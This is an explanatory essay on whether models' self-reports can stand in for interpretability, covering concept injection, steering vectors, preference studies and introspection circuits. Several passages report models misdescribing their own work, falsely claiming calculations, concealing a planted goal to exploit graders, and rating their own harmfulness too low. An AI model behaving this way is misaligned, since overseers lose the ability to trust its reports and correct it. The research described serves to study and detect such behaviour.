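# Whether research on AI self-report replaces or depends on interpretability, and how to fund the two

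## Two ways to find out what a model is doing

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers choose the training data and procedure, but they don't write the rules it uses to pick the next token. Training produces billions of numbers instead of a program they could read. So when a model recommends a diagnosis or cheats on a test, the people who built it often don't know why.

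Researchers can run a model on many prompts and watch what it does, and much safety testing works this way. But this covers only the prompts someone thought to try, and it doesn't show what produced the behaviour. There are two main ways to learn more. One is to ask the model about its own states, reasons or tendencies, and its answers are called self-reports. The other is interpretability, research that explains a model by examining its internal computations. Asking costs almost nothing and anyone with a chat window can do it, while interpretability requires access to the model's internals, specialised tools and a lot of skilled time. The relation between the two matters to funders because, if asking worked well enough, some of the money now spent on interpretability could go elsewhere.

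### Inside the model

Take the prompt "Tell me about bread." The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Gemma3-27B, the open model that Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied most closely, has 62 of them. Each layer adds something to the list at each token:

list after the layer = list before it + what attention adds + what the feed-forward block adds

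Attention brings in information from other tokens, so the last position in the prompt can encode that the topic is bread. The feed-forward block works on each position separately and often supplies facts learned in training. After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to draw the next token. The numbers at all these stages are the model's activations.

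No entry in the list carries the label "bread". Researchers can still find a pattern that stands for it, and Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a simple recipe. Record the activations just before the model begins its reply to "Tell me about bread." Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average:

bread vector = activations for "bread" − average activations for the other words

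Whatever the prompts share, such as the grammar and the request for information, mostly cancels out. The remainder is a steering vector, a pattern of activations linked to a concept. Adding a multiple of it at some layer while the model handles an unrelated prompt makes the output drift towards bread. A small multiple may have no visible effect, and a very large one makes the model lose track of what it was saying or produce garbled text. The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats that assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Lindsey also concedes that a vector may carry meanings the experimenter did not intend.

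Steering vectors make a particular kind of test possible. In concept injection, an experimenter adds the bread vector and then asks the model whether it notices anything and, if so, what. The experimenter chose the vector, so there is ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer. (Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer in Lindsey's version, succeeded about one time in five.)

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations, for example to tell passages about bread from other passages. A good score shows that the information is present, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that the model may not use it. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion step to a middle layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would output if it stopped there. "Bread" may appear among the top candidates long before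 the last layer.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. Researchers don't specify the entries in advance, so they may find one for bread and another for something they never thought to look for. Some entries play no part in the model's behaviour. In circuit analysis, researchers look for the parts of the model that together produce a behaviour, then test their answer by switching those parts off or swapping in activations from a different run.

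The most ambitious form of interpretability is reverse-engineering, which means breaking a model into parts and showing how they produce its behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe fine-grained analysis of the largest models as expensive and sometimes intractable. Activation explainers are among the cheaper methods. These are models that researchers train to take activations as input and describe them in ordinary language. Most start as a copy of the model they describe. Their output reads much like a self-report, which is one reason it is hard to separate asking a model what it is doing from inspecting it.

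### What counts as introspection

Models have learned from a great deal of text in which people explain themselves, so they can produce a convincing self-report whether or not it matches anything inside them. Lindsey therefore counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) have since adopted these criteria in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*.

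The most obvious is accuracy: the report has to be true. A model that claims to know something it does not know fails here.

The report must also be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Claude can correctly say that it is a language model based on the transformer, the standard design for such systems. But it says this because it was trained to, without examining its own architecture.

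Internality requires the causal path to run inside the model, not through text it has already written. Suppose an experimenter injects the bread vector, and the model writes three sentences about crusts before remarking that it seems preoccupied with bread. Any reader of those sentences could have noticed the same thing, so the remark doesn't show internality. In one of Lindsey's trials, the model did this within a single reply. It denied detecting an injected thought, brought up amphitheatres for no apparent reason, and only then reported that something was odd.

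The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register a fact about its own state, not just have that state influence its words. If an experimenter asks "What are you thinking about?" while the bread vector is active, the reply will naturally open with "I am thinking about", and the vector then pushes the next word towards "bread". The answer is correct and grounded, but the model need never have registered that it had a thought about bread. Experimenters therefore prefer to ask whether the model detects an injected thought at all, because a push towards the word "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes". Macar and colleagues concentrate on detection for the same reason, and regard naming the concept as much less surprising. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that any model meets this criterion.

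A self-report is a confabulation if it is plausible but does not draw on the state it describes. A model can confabulate without intending to deceive, and Barez and colleagues list strategic misreporting, where a model conceals what it is doing, as a separate failure. Confabulation can also affect only part of an answer. A model may correctly detect the bread vector and then add that the thought feels warm or intrusive, and the experiment gives no way to tell whether that detail reflects anything.

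*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a looser definition of introspection, which requires only that a report be accurate and that a causal process link it to the internal state. The paper's test case is temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. A model writes a sentence, then infers whether its temperature is high from how unusual the sentence is. A correct inference counts as introspection under this definition.

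Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with the example of a sleeping patient in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes the patient's temperature, wakes them and shows them the thermometer, and the patient correctly reports a fever. This meets the looser definition, because the fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report. But hardly anyone would call it introspection, since the experimenter could read the thermometer just as well.

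The patient lacks privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, which you know about in a way nobody else does, since others have to go by your face, your word or a measurement. For models, privileged access has to be defined by comparison. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model still predicts itself better, it seems to have information that the second could not get from the data. Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, adds that both models must have equivalent resources in training and in use. Song and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring an advantage over any process a third party could use with the same resources. These accounts share the idea that a model with privileged access can describe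 itself better than another model with the same data and resources can.

Some answers a model gives about itself are clearly not introspective. Binder and colleagues point out that a model which gives 6 as the second digit of 9 × 4 has shown nothing about itself, because many models would answer the same. It is less clear whether "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" is introspective. If the model got a lot of negative feedback on multiplication during training, an outsider with the training records could draw the same conclusion. Without such feedback, the report might be introspective.

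### Doing the job and being an input

Economists call two inputs complements if having more of one raises the value of adding the other, and substitutes if having more of one lowers that value. Flour and ovens are complements for a bakery, because another oven is worth more to a baker with plenty of flour. Gas and electric ovens are substitutes, because a baker with enough of one kind has little use for the other.

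The relationship between self-report and interpretability raises two separate questions. The first is whether self-report can replace interpretability. For example, could a company find out whether its model has a hidden goal by asking the model instead of examining its activations? The second is whether research on self-report needs interpretability. Could researchers make models good at describing themselves, and know that they had succeeded, without examining the models' internals?

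Self-report can replace interpretability in some cases and still depend on it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a method in which researchers run interpretability procedures on a model and then train the model to give explanations that agree with the results. For example, if a procedure shows that the word "bakery" in a prompt pushed the model towards answering "bread", researchers train the model to report that. If the training generalises, a user can later ask about a prompt that nobody has analysed and get roughly what the procedure would have shown. But researchers need interpretability to produce the explanations used in training, and they will need more of it to find out how far the training generalised. Similarly, a blood test can spare most patients a biopsy even if doctors needed biopsies to validate the test.

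Self-report and interpretability can be substitutes for someone who wants an answer about a model and complements for someone developing methods to get one. A funder might well change which interpretability work to pay for without cutting the total. Lindsey anticipates a similar shift, in which interpretability's main role moves from dissecting mechanisms to building "lie detectors" that validate what models report about themselves. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes an early version, which uses interpretability tools to test whether a self-report and the behaviour it describes have a common internal cause, without evaluating what the report claims. So far the method works only for simple preferences, and it can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones.

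Interpretability can also depend on self-report. Barez and colleagues recommend using self-reports as initial hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervening on the model. This approach still requires interpretability.

### Where researchers disagree

There are three views on how self-report research relates to interpretability. The replacement view is that asking a suitably trained model can do much of what people hoped reverse-engineering would do. The checking view is that a self-report deserves little trust until interpretability has confirmed it, so more self-report research calls for more interpretability research. The merger view is that the two are becoming one field, in which models learn to explain their own internals and interpretability provides the training data and the tests.

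Few researchers argue that self-report can completely replace interpretability. Binder and colleagues expressed that hope most plainly, writing that "we could simply ask the model" about its beliefs and goals, but they also found that their successes on simple tasks did not extend to more complex ones. Macar and colleagues express a similar hope at the start of a paper on reverse-engineering how a model detects injected concepts. Li is optimistic about models that explain themselves but lists supervision and verification among the unsolved problems.

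The sceptics also see some use for self-report. Barez and colleagues think it helps in deciding quickly what to investigate, but they call it relatively weak evidence. They consider it insufficient for showing that a model has no hidden objective, or for any setting where the model has strong incentives to misreport. The remaining disagreement is about how much interpretability work can be replaced by asking the model, and it depends on three questions.

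1. Do injected-concept tests show that ordinary self-reports can be trusted? In ordinary use nobody has added anything to the activations, and the state in question may be a motive or a plan, which is a lot more complicated than the thought of bread. If success does not carry over, some of the most direct evidence for introspection has little bearing on the reports that a user or auditor would rely on.

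2. Can researchers check a self-report without opening the model? They might change one thing in the prompt and rerun the model to see whether its behaviour changes, which is a counterfactual test. Or they might train a hidden tendency into a model, a planted behaviour, so that they know what an honest answer would contain. If outside checks of this kind are good enough, research on self-report can manage without interpretability as an input, and the checking view loses its main argument.

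3. Does a model have privileged access to itself? *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the results so far as mixed. A negative answer would hurt the replacement view less than one might expect. If an outside model can describe the target equally well on the same budget, there is no special reason to ask the target, but reverse-engineering has still lost work to a cheaper method. The merger view has more at stake, because Li's case for it rests largely on models explaining themselves more faithfully than an outsider with the same resources could.

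## The case that asking the model can replace much reverse-engineering

The main argument for replacement is that asking a model takes less work than reverse-engineering it. Binder and colleagues proposed asking the model as an alternative to painstaking analysis of its internal workings, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* opens with a similar hope.

### Why asking is cheap

Specialists who reverse-engineer a model must redo much of their work for each new model, while asking a question still takes one query. Even a probe, one of the simplest interpretability tools, requires access to the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), and researchers must train a new probe for each model and each concept. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) give these requirements as reasons for wanting a method that works without access to a model's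 internals, on proprietary systems as well as open ones.

Asking is also more flexible than using a probe, which tests for a single concept, such as bread. A user who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application can ask, then follow up on anything odd in the reply. Li suggests follow-up questions as an alternative to special-purpose tools, but only for models trained to answer them faithfully.

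The boldest claim is that asking may become more useful relative to reverse-engineering as models grow, because bigger models are harder to reverse-engineer but may be better at describing themselves. Martorell and Bianchi found some support for this. They had small Llama models (open models from Meta) chat with a simulated user and, at each turn, rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They then compared the ratings with the readings of probes for the same states. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 for a model with 3 billion parameters and reached about 0.93 for one with 8 billion.

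But the digits the models wrote were nearly useless, because they kept writing the same few. Martorell and Bianchi got their results by averaging over the probabilities the model gave each digit, which someone typing into a chat window can't see. They also needed the probes to find out that the ratings meant anything.

### Teaching models to describe themselves

Much of the optimism rests on training, because an ordinary model's self-reports may just echo how people talk about themselves. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) proposed the basic method. Developers would train a model on many kinds of questions about itself to which they already know the answers, and would try to remove any training incentive for it to describe itself in a particular way. If the model then did well on kinds of questions it had never trained on, it might have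 learned to consult its internal states, and developers could start asking questions whose answers nobody knows.

Perez and Long wanted to ask models whether they have experiences or desires that matter morally, but someone looking for a hidden goal could use the same method. They were not confident that it would work, and they also wanted to check whether a model's answers stay consistent across contexts, whether similar models agree, and whether interpretability reveals a matching internal state.

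Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models can sometimes describe a new tendency without any training in self-description. They fine-tuned finished models, or trained them further, on examples that showed a behaviour, such as making risky decisions, but never described it. According to Lindsey, when they asked one of these models about its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking".

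That is a one-word answer, and a guess would often be right. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a harder test. They invented 100 shoppers with names such as Macbeth, who was buying a condo, and Thor, who was buying a refrigerator. Each shopper compared two options on five attributes. For every attribute the researchers drew a secret weight at random between −100 and 100, and the shopper always took the option with the higher score:

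score = weight 1 × attribute 1 + … + weight 5 × attribute 5

If Macbeth has a weight of 80 on natural light and −40 on ceiling height, he wants a bright condo with low ceilings and cares twice as much about the light.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without ever showing them the shoppers' weights. They then gave the models new choices and worked out from the answers which weights each model was using. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their own choices, they asked each model to state those weights. The weights were random, so the models could not guess them by common sense.

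Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models the kind of training Perez and Long had proposed. They provided the correct weights for half of the shoppers and tested the models on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new shoppers with no planted weights, for whom the models had to use their own ideas of preferences, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models stated and the weights they used, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

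| What the models described | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, before training in self-description | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after training | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Their own weights for new shoppers, before training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Their own weights for new shoppers, after training | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Planted weights, as guessed by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variation in the weights unexplained. But the best result for people on this kind of task is only about 0.8, and the training required no interpretability, since the researchers already had the right answers. (The smaller model did about as well as the larger one, which is awkward for the idea that self-report improves with scale.)

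The result for new shoppers matters most to the replacement view, because it suggests that the models learned something more general than how to recite planted facts. It is also the easiest to explain away, because a model can use common sense to decide what Jean Valjean would buy and then use the same common sense to guess the weights. Random weights ruled this out for the planted preferences, but the weights behind the model's own preferences aren't random. Plunkett and colleagues also tested only choices of this kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would help with other reports, such as those about a plan.

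Asking may not even have saved effort here. Plunkett and colleagues asked each model about a shopper ten times, and used 50 choices per shopper to measure the weights directly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a follow-up from October 2026, used 24 questions and 16 choices. When a tendency shows up in simple choices, watching the model takes about as much effort as asking it, and nobody would have used reverse-engineering to find the tendency.

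The follow-up trained open models from the Qwen3 family on similar shoppers, without any training in self-description. Every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to describe the planted preferences accurately. Even its descriptions lagged far behind its choices at first. Early in the main run, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, while its reports correlated with its choices at 0.25. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. This is better evidence that self-report improves with scale. It also means that two versions of a model can behave in much the same way and answer the same question in the same format, while only one describes itself accurately.

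### Harm and misconduct

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested self-report on a subject closer to a safety team's concerns than condos and cereals. Training a model on narrow bad examples can make it harmful in general. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then trained them back with correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the model's replies for harm and asked the model how harmful it was. Across 15 models, the rankings by scored harm and by self-reported harm agreed well, with a correlation of 0.79.

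The averages for the trivia models are less reassuring. On scales from 0 to 1, measured harm was 0.71 after the bad training and self-rated harm was 0.62. After the corrective training, measured harm was still 0.43, but self-rated harm had dropped to 0.14. The scales are not strictly comparable, because Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Still, the gap was largest after the corrective training, when it matters most. The smaller models kept producing harmful replies after their self-ratings had fallen, so a developer who checked the repair by asking them would have thought it had worked.

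At OpenAI, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to add a confession of specific misconduct after the main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), they rewarded honesty in the confession separately from success at the task, and the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour. Without this separation, a model that had cheated would lose reward by admitting it. Another team trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and found that the models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. This is close to the generalisation Perez and Long hoped for.

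Both methods train the parameters that the model uses for its ordinary work, so the honesty training could in theory make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest persona in an add-on that stays switched off while the model produces its main answer.

A model may be able to write a useful confession by rereading its own answer, without introspecting. Such a confession is more a substitute for having people or programs read transcripts than for reverse-engineering. Training a model to confess honestly also requires some way to tell which confessions are honest.

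### Who knows the right answer

A cheap question does not give a cheap answer if someone has to establish separately whether the answer is true. Suppose a developer checks a model's self-reports once and then relies on them for many other questions. Then, roughly:

cost per usable answer = cost of asking + cost of validation ÷ number of questions the validation covers

Asking a model costs very little, so the case for replacement depends on how many questions one validation can cover. Asking would be far cheaper than any alternative if accuracy about shoppers' preferences were good evidence of accuracy about hidden goals, but most of the saving disappears if every topic needs its own validation.

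Researchers in the fine-tuning studies could easily validate the models' self-reports because they had trained the tendencies into the models themselves, or could measure them by watching the models' behavior. When a model has picked up a goal by accident, researchers have no known answer to check its self-report against.

Planting a tendency also creates a subtler problem, which Morris and Plunkett (2025) call causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Training a model to take risks may also separately teach it that it takes risks. In that case, the model would still report taking risks even if it stopped taking them. Betley and colleagues conceded that their result might reflect "two different effects of the same training data", and Plunkett and colleagues concede something similar about the shoppers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs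 Introspect?*, consider the shopper experiment's controls strong but note that the experiment doesn't rule out causal bypassing.

Stored knowledge of this sort can still be useful. Morris and Plunkett worry that it may fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply a fact for each one. Vaugrante and colleagues' trivia models may be an example, since the corrective training changed their self-descriptions more than their behavior.

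Lindsey is more optimistic, and cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a single steering vector was the only means by which the model could learn to seek risk. The model still described itself as risk-seeking, which Lindsey takes as a sign that the report is at least partly introspective. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also found that one steering vector could capture most of the effect of such training. But they found that different tasks had separate internal representations and that self-awareness was specific to each domain. If that is typical, each validation of a self-report will cover few questions.

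When critics complain that asking the model requires answer keys, people who favour asking can fairly reply that interpretability needs them too. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* concedes that no internal measure can be validated without some setting where the truth is known.

They can also reply that the known answers are needed only for training, and that what matters is whether the model stays accurate afterwards. *Introspective Coupling* has the most encouraging result on this. Its experiments trained models to explain their behaviour while other training was changing that behaviour. The explanations kept up with the changes without new answers, both for refusals and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A model that had only memorised the original answers would have fallen behind. The effect depended on the explanations used in training staying close enough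 to what the model actually did, so known answers are still needed. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues say a shortage of such answers makes this training hard to scale, and they get more by planting more behaviours.

The worst results for the replacement view concern tendencies that nobody planted. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine existing tests of behaviour, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools, to measure how often each of 12 models misbehaved in different situations. They also asked the models to predict those rates. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behaviour (0.04). One Llama model, asked how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, predicted 0% for every subject.

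Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But the correlation was just as high (0.28) when Blandfort and Pawar asked about "capable AI agents in general", so the answers seem to draw on general information about AI assistants rather than anything particular to the model. The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. Their estimates of their own rates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. The frontier models in the study were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

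This is consistent with the shopper experiments. Those preferences were simple and consistent, the models had learned them from thousands of examples, and a preference about ceiling heights hardly makes a model look good or bad. But the questions that might lead someone to pay for reverse-engineering are mostly about misconduct, where the bias towards flattering answers is strongest.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to fix this by fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they were trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so they were partly describing what they used to be like. The gains did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. *Introspective Coupling* suggests the opposite, perhaps because it trained models to explain particular predictions, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across whole situations.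 Until we know when such training carries over, developers who want to rely on self-reports about lying will have to validate them on lying.

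## The case that self-report needs interpretability to check it

Researchers could check the shopper reports because preferences show up in choices. It is harder to check a model's report of how it reached an answer, or of what it was representing while it read a prompt, because very different internal processes can produce the same text. As Lindsey argues, conversation alone can't distinguish introspection from confabulation. Follow-up questions don't help much, because each reply is another self-report. Researchers need independent evidence of the internal state, which, on the checking view, interpretability should provide.

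### A right answer with a wrong explanation

The best-known example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of research by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reports that the model uses two paths at once. One estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

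When the researchers asked the model how it added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The circuit uses a different method. But the schoolbook method also gives the right result, so a user who checked the explanation line by line would find nothing wrong with it.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. If that's right, ordinary training does little to make the explanation match the process, and the same gap could open for any skill that people write about. (Lindsey pointed out to Scientific American that humans may not know how they do sums in their heads either. That is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a true explanation.)

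In a more worrying case from the same research, Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate. It sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers' tools found no trace of one. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, by contrast, it wrote out its steps, and the researchers found a matching intermediate step inside the model. They also studied a version of Claude with a planted goal, to exploit the biases of the models that grade responses during training. It was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found internal patterns that represented it.

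In 2025, understanding the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, and the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. The failure to find a cosine calculation is therefore weaker evidence than the addition result, because the calculation could have happened in the part the method missed. For addition, the researchers found what the model did instead. But that result covers one kind of problem in one small model, so we can't infer from it how often explanations go wrong.

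### Choosing the state in advance

Concept injection avoids most of the tracing, because the experimenter already knows the state. Lindsey's experiment went as follows.

1. Lindsey built steering vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, using the "Tell me about bread" recipe with 100 other words for the average.
2. A prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and would do so on half of the trials.
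3. On injection trials, Lindsey added one of the vectors at a single layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply. Lindsey repeated this at many layers and four strengths.
4. The prompt asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.
5. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To pass, a reply had to be coherent, claim to have noticed a thought, and name the right concept. To satisfy internality, the claim had to come before the concept or together with it.

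Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the right word about 20% of the time. That is far above chance, since a model that was guessing would have to get both the yes or no and the word right. In 100 trials without an injection, the models never claimed to detect one. But the 20% is the best result from a search over layers and injection strengths, and it came from a layer roughly two-thirds of the way through the model.

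Such a result has several possible mundane explanations, and Lindsey tested some of them. One is that the vectors simply make the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. Another is that the vector makes the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought could be the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept, and Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

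Random vectors had to be much stronger before the model noticed them, and even then it noticed only 9 out of 100. Reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. But the words that the model named in response to random and reversed vectors followed no pattern (they included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania"), and Lindsey suspects that it made them up. If so, the reply "yes, I notice a thought about Pennsylvania" was true except for "about Pennsylvania", which was confabulated, and a reader couldn't tell that from the reply.

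The wording of the question mattered too. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies under injection suggested introspection, so a developer who relied on the yes answers would have learned very little.

This experiment uses fairly little interpretability. Lindsey had to write a state into the model, which is much easier than finding an unknown state or explaining a circuit. But the method only works for states that someone knows how to write. A vector for "bread" takes a few minutes to make, but Lindsey leaves open whether the method could extend to whole statements, preferences or tendencies. Critics also dispute how much detecting an artificial disturbance has to do with ordinary self-reports.

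### Thoughts, text and forced words

An injected vector might make the model misread its prompt, as if it had contained the word "bread". To test this, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to give the word it was thinking about. A repetition counted only if it was exact, and a word counted only if it was closer to the injected concept than to nine others. Every model did well above chance on both tasks, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. However, the Opus models seemed to do much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

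In a further experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, wrote its one-word response, "bread", for it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said it was an accident. But when Lindsey added the bread vector to the activations on the earlier sentence, the model became more likely to say that it had meant the word, and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the forced word had no similar effect. So the model's answer about whether it meant a word depends partly on what it was representing before the word appeared.

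This is good evidence that the model draws on its own earlier states. It also shows how to produce a false report, since the model never chose the word. If something has tampered with an internal state, a self-report that depends on it can be wrong about what happened.

The forced-word effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the model, and the layer that worked best for injected thoughts had no effect on forced words. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably use different mechanisms. If so, a model that passes one test of introspection may well fail another, and researchers will need separate evidence to check each kind of report.

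Lindsey also asked models to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while writing an unrelated sentence. The models' activations resembled the aquarium vector more than when they were told not to think about the word, although there was some resemblance even then. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect. In Opus 4.1 the resemblance disappeared by the last layer, so the word had practically no influence on the sentence. Someone reading the output could not have known whether the model had followed the instruction.

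### How a model notices an injection

A pass rate doesn't explain how a model passes. Macar and colleagues investigated this in Gemma3-27B, using 500 concepts. They split the output of the model's feed-forward blocks into features, which are directions that respond to particular kinds of content. They then looked for the ones that affect whether the model says yes or no.

Macar and colleagues found a circuit with two stages. In the layers just after the injection, features they call evidence carriers respond to disturbances, each in its own preferred direction. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and each contributes only a little. Some relate to the injected concept, so injecting "bread" activates features for food, while others are generic. Later layers contain "gate" features, which are active by default and push the model towards answering no. When the evidence carriers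 respond strongly enough, they suppress the gates, and the model can then report an injected thought.

Macar and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the gates. When they injected a concept but reset the top gates to their normal levels, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected no concept but copied in the gate levels from injected runs, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. They also switched off the 200 features that pushed the model hardest towards answering yes, which made no real difference. That counts against the idea that injection merely makes the model agreeable, and does so more strongly than Lindsey's unrelated questions could.

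The model could still name many of the concepts after the gates had returned to normal. When the researchers started its reply with a claim to have detected a thought, it named the right concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before. Detection and naming seem to rely on mostly separate mechanisms, which fits Lindsey's suspicion that a model can be right about one while making up the other.

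*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traces the ability to preference training, in which a model sees a better and a worse reply to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. The version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so its claims did not show whether a thought had been injected. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, was no better after it had learned to imitate good replies. It began to tell the difference only after preference training.

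Macar and colleagues then ran this training themselves. With 5,000 pairs of replies, the model detected injections about 14 percentage points more often than it falsely claimed them. When they trained it on only the better reply from each pair, it still made false claims more often than it detected injections. The subject of the replies hardly mattered, and the effect remained when they left out any one subject.

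Nobody designed preference training to teach models to notice injected thoughts, so a developer who changes it for another reason could weaken that ability or make models habitually claim thoughts that aren't there. The replies alone might not reveal this, because the version of Gemma without preference training also said yes to many real injections.

Ordinary testing also seems to understate what models can detect. At a weaker injection strength, one intervention on Gemma's internals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected the injection and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. In a separate experiment, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector to improve these reports. It raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false positives.

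This gives the replacement view some support, since models may be able to report much more than they normally do. But more detection is only useful if false alarms stay rare. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 cases, 100 of which contain something worth reporting. At the original rates, the model would flag about 11 of the 100 and raise no false alarms. After the first intervention, it would flag about 64 but also raise more than 700 false alarms. Those rates come from tests in which the researchers knew whether they had injected anything. Without that knowledge, the auditor would see nearly 800 reports and not know what share of them to believe.

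Macar and colleagues don't know whether improving a model's reports about injected concepts would also improve its reports about things such as deception. They suggest using self-reports in safety-critical settings as an extra signal, not as an authority, and they describe questioning a model as a complement to interpretability.

### Detections that never reach the reply

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a model that almost always denies detecting an injected concept. They added a vector representing a concept to the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They had written that exchange in advance, and they removed the vector before asking the model whether it had detected an injection. The model therefore couldn't detect the injection from odd things it had said or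 from a vector that was still active. It had to use the activations stored from the first exchange.

The model's answers gave almost no sign that it had noticed the injection, which raised the probability of a yes only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens to the middle layers, they found a clear difference. It appeared around layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of a yes after an injection was close to 100%. That probability then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

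They could also bring some of this out by changing the prompt. They gave the model a document that explained how a transformer could use its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of a yes after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the probability without one rose only to 0.8%.

To find out whether the model had information about the particular concept, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a numbered list of nine and asked for the number of the injected one. They reshuffled the list between trials, so that a tendency to say a certain word or digit would not help. They then measured how much the model's choice revealed about the right answer, in bits:

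perfect score = log₂(9) ≈ 3.17 bits

A model that guessed at random would score 0. With the standard description of the injection, the score was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 with it. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. Even with that prompt, the model never identified "bread" or "cats", though it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time.

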